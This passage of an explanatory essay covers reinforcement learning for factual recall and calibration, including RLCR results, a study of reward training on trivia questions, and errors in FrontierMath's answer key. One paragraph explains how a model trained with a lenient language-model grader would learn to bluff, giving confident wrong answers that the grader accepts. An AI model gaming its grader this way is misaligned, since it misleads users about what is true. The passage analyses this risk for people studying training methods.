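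The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with several paragraphs of text. For some questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They then tested the model on more HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

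| Further training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR was about one point less accurate on HotpotQA than the ordinary reward-trained model but far better calibrated. On the other datasets its calibration error was about half as large but still high, and it sometimes expressed high confidence in two incompatible answers to the same question. It also wrote longer reasoning, averaging 249 tokens per HotpotQA question compared with 92. Most of the improvement in calibration remained when the researchers told the model to skip its analysis of uncertainty, which cut the length to 113 tokens and raised the calibration error to 0.09. Asking the ordinary reward-trained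 model for the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Rewarding only correct answers reduced calibration error on HotpotQA, because accuracy rose while stated confidence stayed high. The error grew on the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed. In both cases it almost exactly equals the share of wrong answers, as it would if the model's stated confidence were always 100%.

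The formula for expected reward helps to explain this overconfidence. If a model's best answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, the model earns the most reward by giving that answer every time. It becomes more accurate when it stops copying the proportions in its training text, but its probabilities no longer show how often it will be right. This may be why reinforcement learning left GPT-4 less well calibrated. The probabilities can still help to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, though. On HotpotQA, the probabilities that the ordinary reward-trained model gave to the words of its answers ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72 percent of the time. Its stated confidence did so only 50 percent of the time, no better than chance.

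### New facts or better recall

A model learns very little about the right answer from being told that its answer is wrong. A model that has never read a person's birthday might guess it after a few hundred attempts and then learn it from the reward, but this would be a slow way to learn facts. Reward should work much better on facts that the model has stored and sometimes produces.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Reasoning* with short factual questions that models had to answer without writing reasoning first. They removed every test question that asked for a fact in the training questions, so a model couldn't learn the test answers during training. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B.

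| Question set | Before training | After copying reference answers | After reward for right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% | 29.5% | 46.4% |
| PopQA | 23.5% | 29.5% | 31.4% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% | 5.4% | 4.7% |

Reward training also raised the accuracy of the much larger Qwen2.5 72B on Natural Questions from 34.6 to 49.6 percent. Reward training sometimes beat copying only slightly. On PopQA, Qwen2.5 7B scored 22.3 percent after reward training and 22.1 percent after copying.

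To find out where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question from the models before training. Of the questions a model had first failed, training corrected about 84 percent when the right answer had appeared at least 65 times in those samples, about 52 percent when it had appeared 9 to 16 times, and 6 to 13 percent when it had never appeared. The trained models often did as well with one or two attempts as the original models did with 16 or 32. With 256 attempts, the original models nearly matched the trained ones.

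These results support the view that reward training mostly helps models recall facts they had already stored. Success within 256 attempts is weaker evidence for this, because a model can guess a country or a year by luck in that many tries. Luck doesn't easily explain the large gains on a single attempt. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the original models helped only slightly, so training must have done more than reinforce the answers they already favoured. It made some correct answers more likely than wrong ones that had been more common, even for facts that were not in the training questions. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result, in which reward training on rare facts helped models state common facts that they previously could not.

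The most useful training questions were those the models had failed to answer correctly in 128 attempts. They made up about 18 percent of the training data, yet training on them alone produced about 83 percent of the full gain. The models occasionally answered one correctly during training, and GRPO rewards a rare success heavily. On SimpleQA, where the models started at around 5 percent accuracy, successes were probably too rare for this to work.

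Some of the measured gain may come from changes in how the answers are worded. A language model graded the answers, and the researchers compared its grades with people's on a sample of 200. Agreement rose from 89 percent before training to 95 percent after, and every disagreement was over an answer that people accepted and the grader rejected. If this pattern holds generally, about 6 points of improvement could come from answers that are easier for the grader to recognise as correct. This is too little to explain the gains of 13 to 16 points on Natural Questions, but it could account for most of the gain on PopQA.

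Reward training therefore helps most with step 3 of the argument, that a user can retrieve what the model has stored. It can also help with step 4 where the text is wrong, but only if someone has put the truth in the answer key. If a model then gives a popular myth 55 percent of the time and the truth 45 percent, nearly half its attempts will earn a reward, and training can quickly make the truth its usual answer.

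### Where checks are scarce

Mathematics and programming suit this kind of training because software can check the answers. In FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, a model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. Training can reward a coding model for writing a program that passes tests.

Facts stated in words are harder to check. When Yang and colleagues required an exact match with the answer key, they rejected many right answers that were worded differently, and training brought little improvement. They therefore used a language model as the judge, which required tens of millions of verdicts. Their questions also had short answers. A key can list a historical date or the standard dose of a drug, but questions such as why a government fell, or what to advise a patient with three illnesses, have no short answer to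 match. A judge would have to assess many claims in each answer, some of which the key may not mention.

Training on subjects that are easy to check may help with other subjects, but the evidence is modest. When Damani and colleagues rewarded a model for right answers to mathematics problems, its accuracy on five other question sets rose from 47.8 to 52.5 percent, but its calibration error also rose, from 0.45 to 0.49.

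A model also learns to give whatever answers earn the reward, including wrong ones that the grader accepts. Kalai and colleagues note that several major benchmarks use language models as graders, and that these sometimes mark a wrong but confident answer as correct. Training with such a grader would reward bluffing whenever the grader missed the error. Yang and colleagues looked for wrongly accepted answers and found none. That is reassuring for short factual answers, but it is little evidence about long ones, where a grader has more chances to miss an error.

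### Errors in the answer key

People write answer keys, so keys contain mistakes for many of the same reasons that other text does. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, yet many still had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On June 12, after people had reviewed the problems, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42 percent of them. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 147 of the original 350.

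This doesn't mean that 42 percent of the answers were wrong, since an error can also lie in the wording of a problem. FrontierMath is also far harder than most training questions, and harder problems are probably easier to get wrong. But it shows that expert review alone doesn't make a key reliable. (The test also gives no credit for declining. A wrong answer and no answer both score zero.)

The effect of a wrong answer key on training depends on the mistake. If the key to a hard problem has an arbitrary wrong number, none of the model's attempts will match it, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A mistake that people commonly make is worse, because the model will sometimes make it too and be rewarded. If the rules also penalise wrong answers, a correct answer that the key marks wrong teaches the model to decline a question it could have answered.

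Rewards for calibration cannot remove the dependence on the answer key either. A model trained with RLCR learns to state the probability that its answer matches the key. This equals the probability that the answer is true only if the key is right.

### Questions on which experts disagree

When a question has no agreed answer, one solution is to ask how a particular person answered it. *Chronologic* asks how the historian Basu explained the arrival of Western education in India, which has a definite answer even though historians may dispute his explanation. Rewarding correct answers to such questions could teach a model to describe each side accurately, but not to judge which side is right.

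Another option is to score the model against the spread of expert opinion. If 70 percent of specialists favour one explanation, a Brier reward based on the view of a randomly chosen specialist is highest on average when the model gives that explanation a probability of 70 percent. The user then learns how divided the field is, which a single confident answer would not show. But this still trains the model to imitate people, though better-informed ones, and rewards it for repeating their errors. In the eighteenth century, it would have rewarded a model for giving the phlogiston theory a high probability.

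Later events can sometimes provide an answer key that doesn't depend on opinion. Economists may disagree about next year's inflation, and doctors about whether a new drug will work, but training can later reward the answers that match a published price index or the result of a clinical trial. Disputes about the causes of past events can rarely be tested this way, so an answer key for them can usually record only what historians think.
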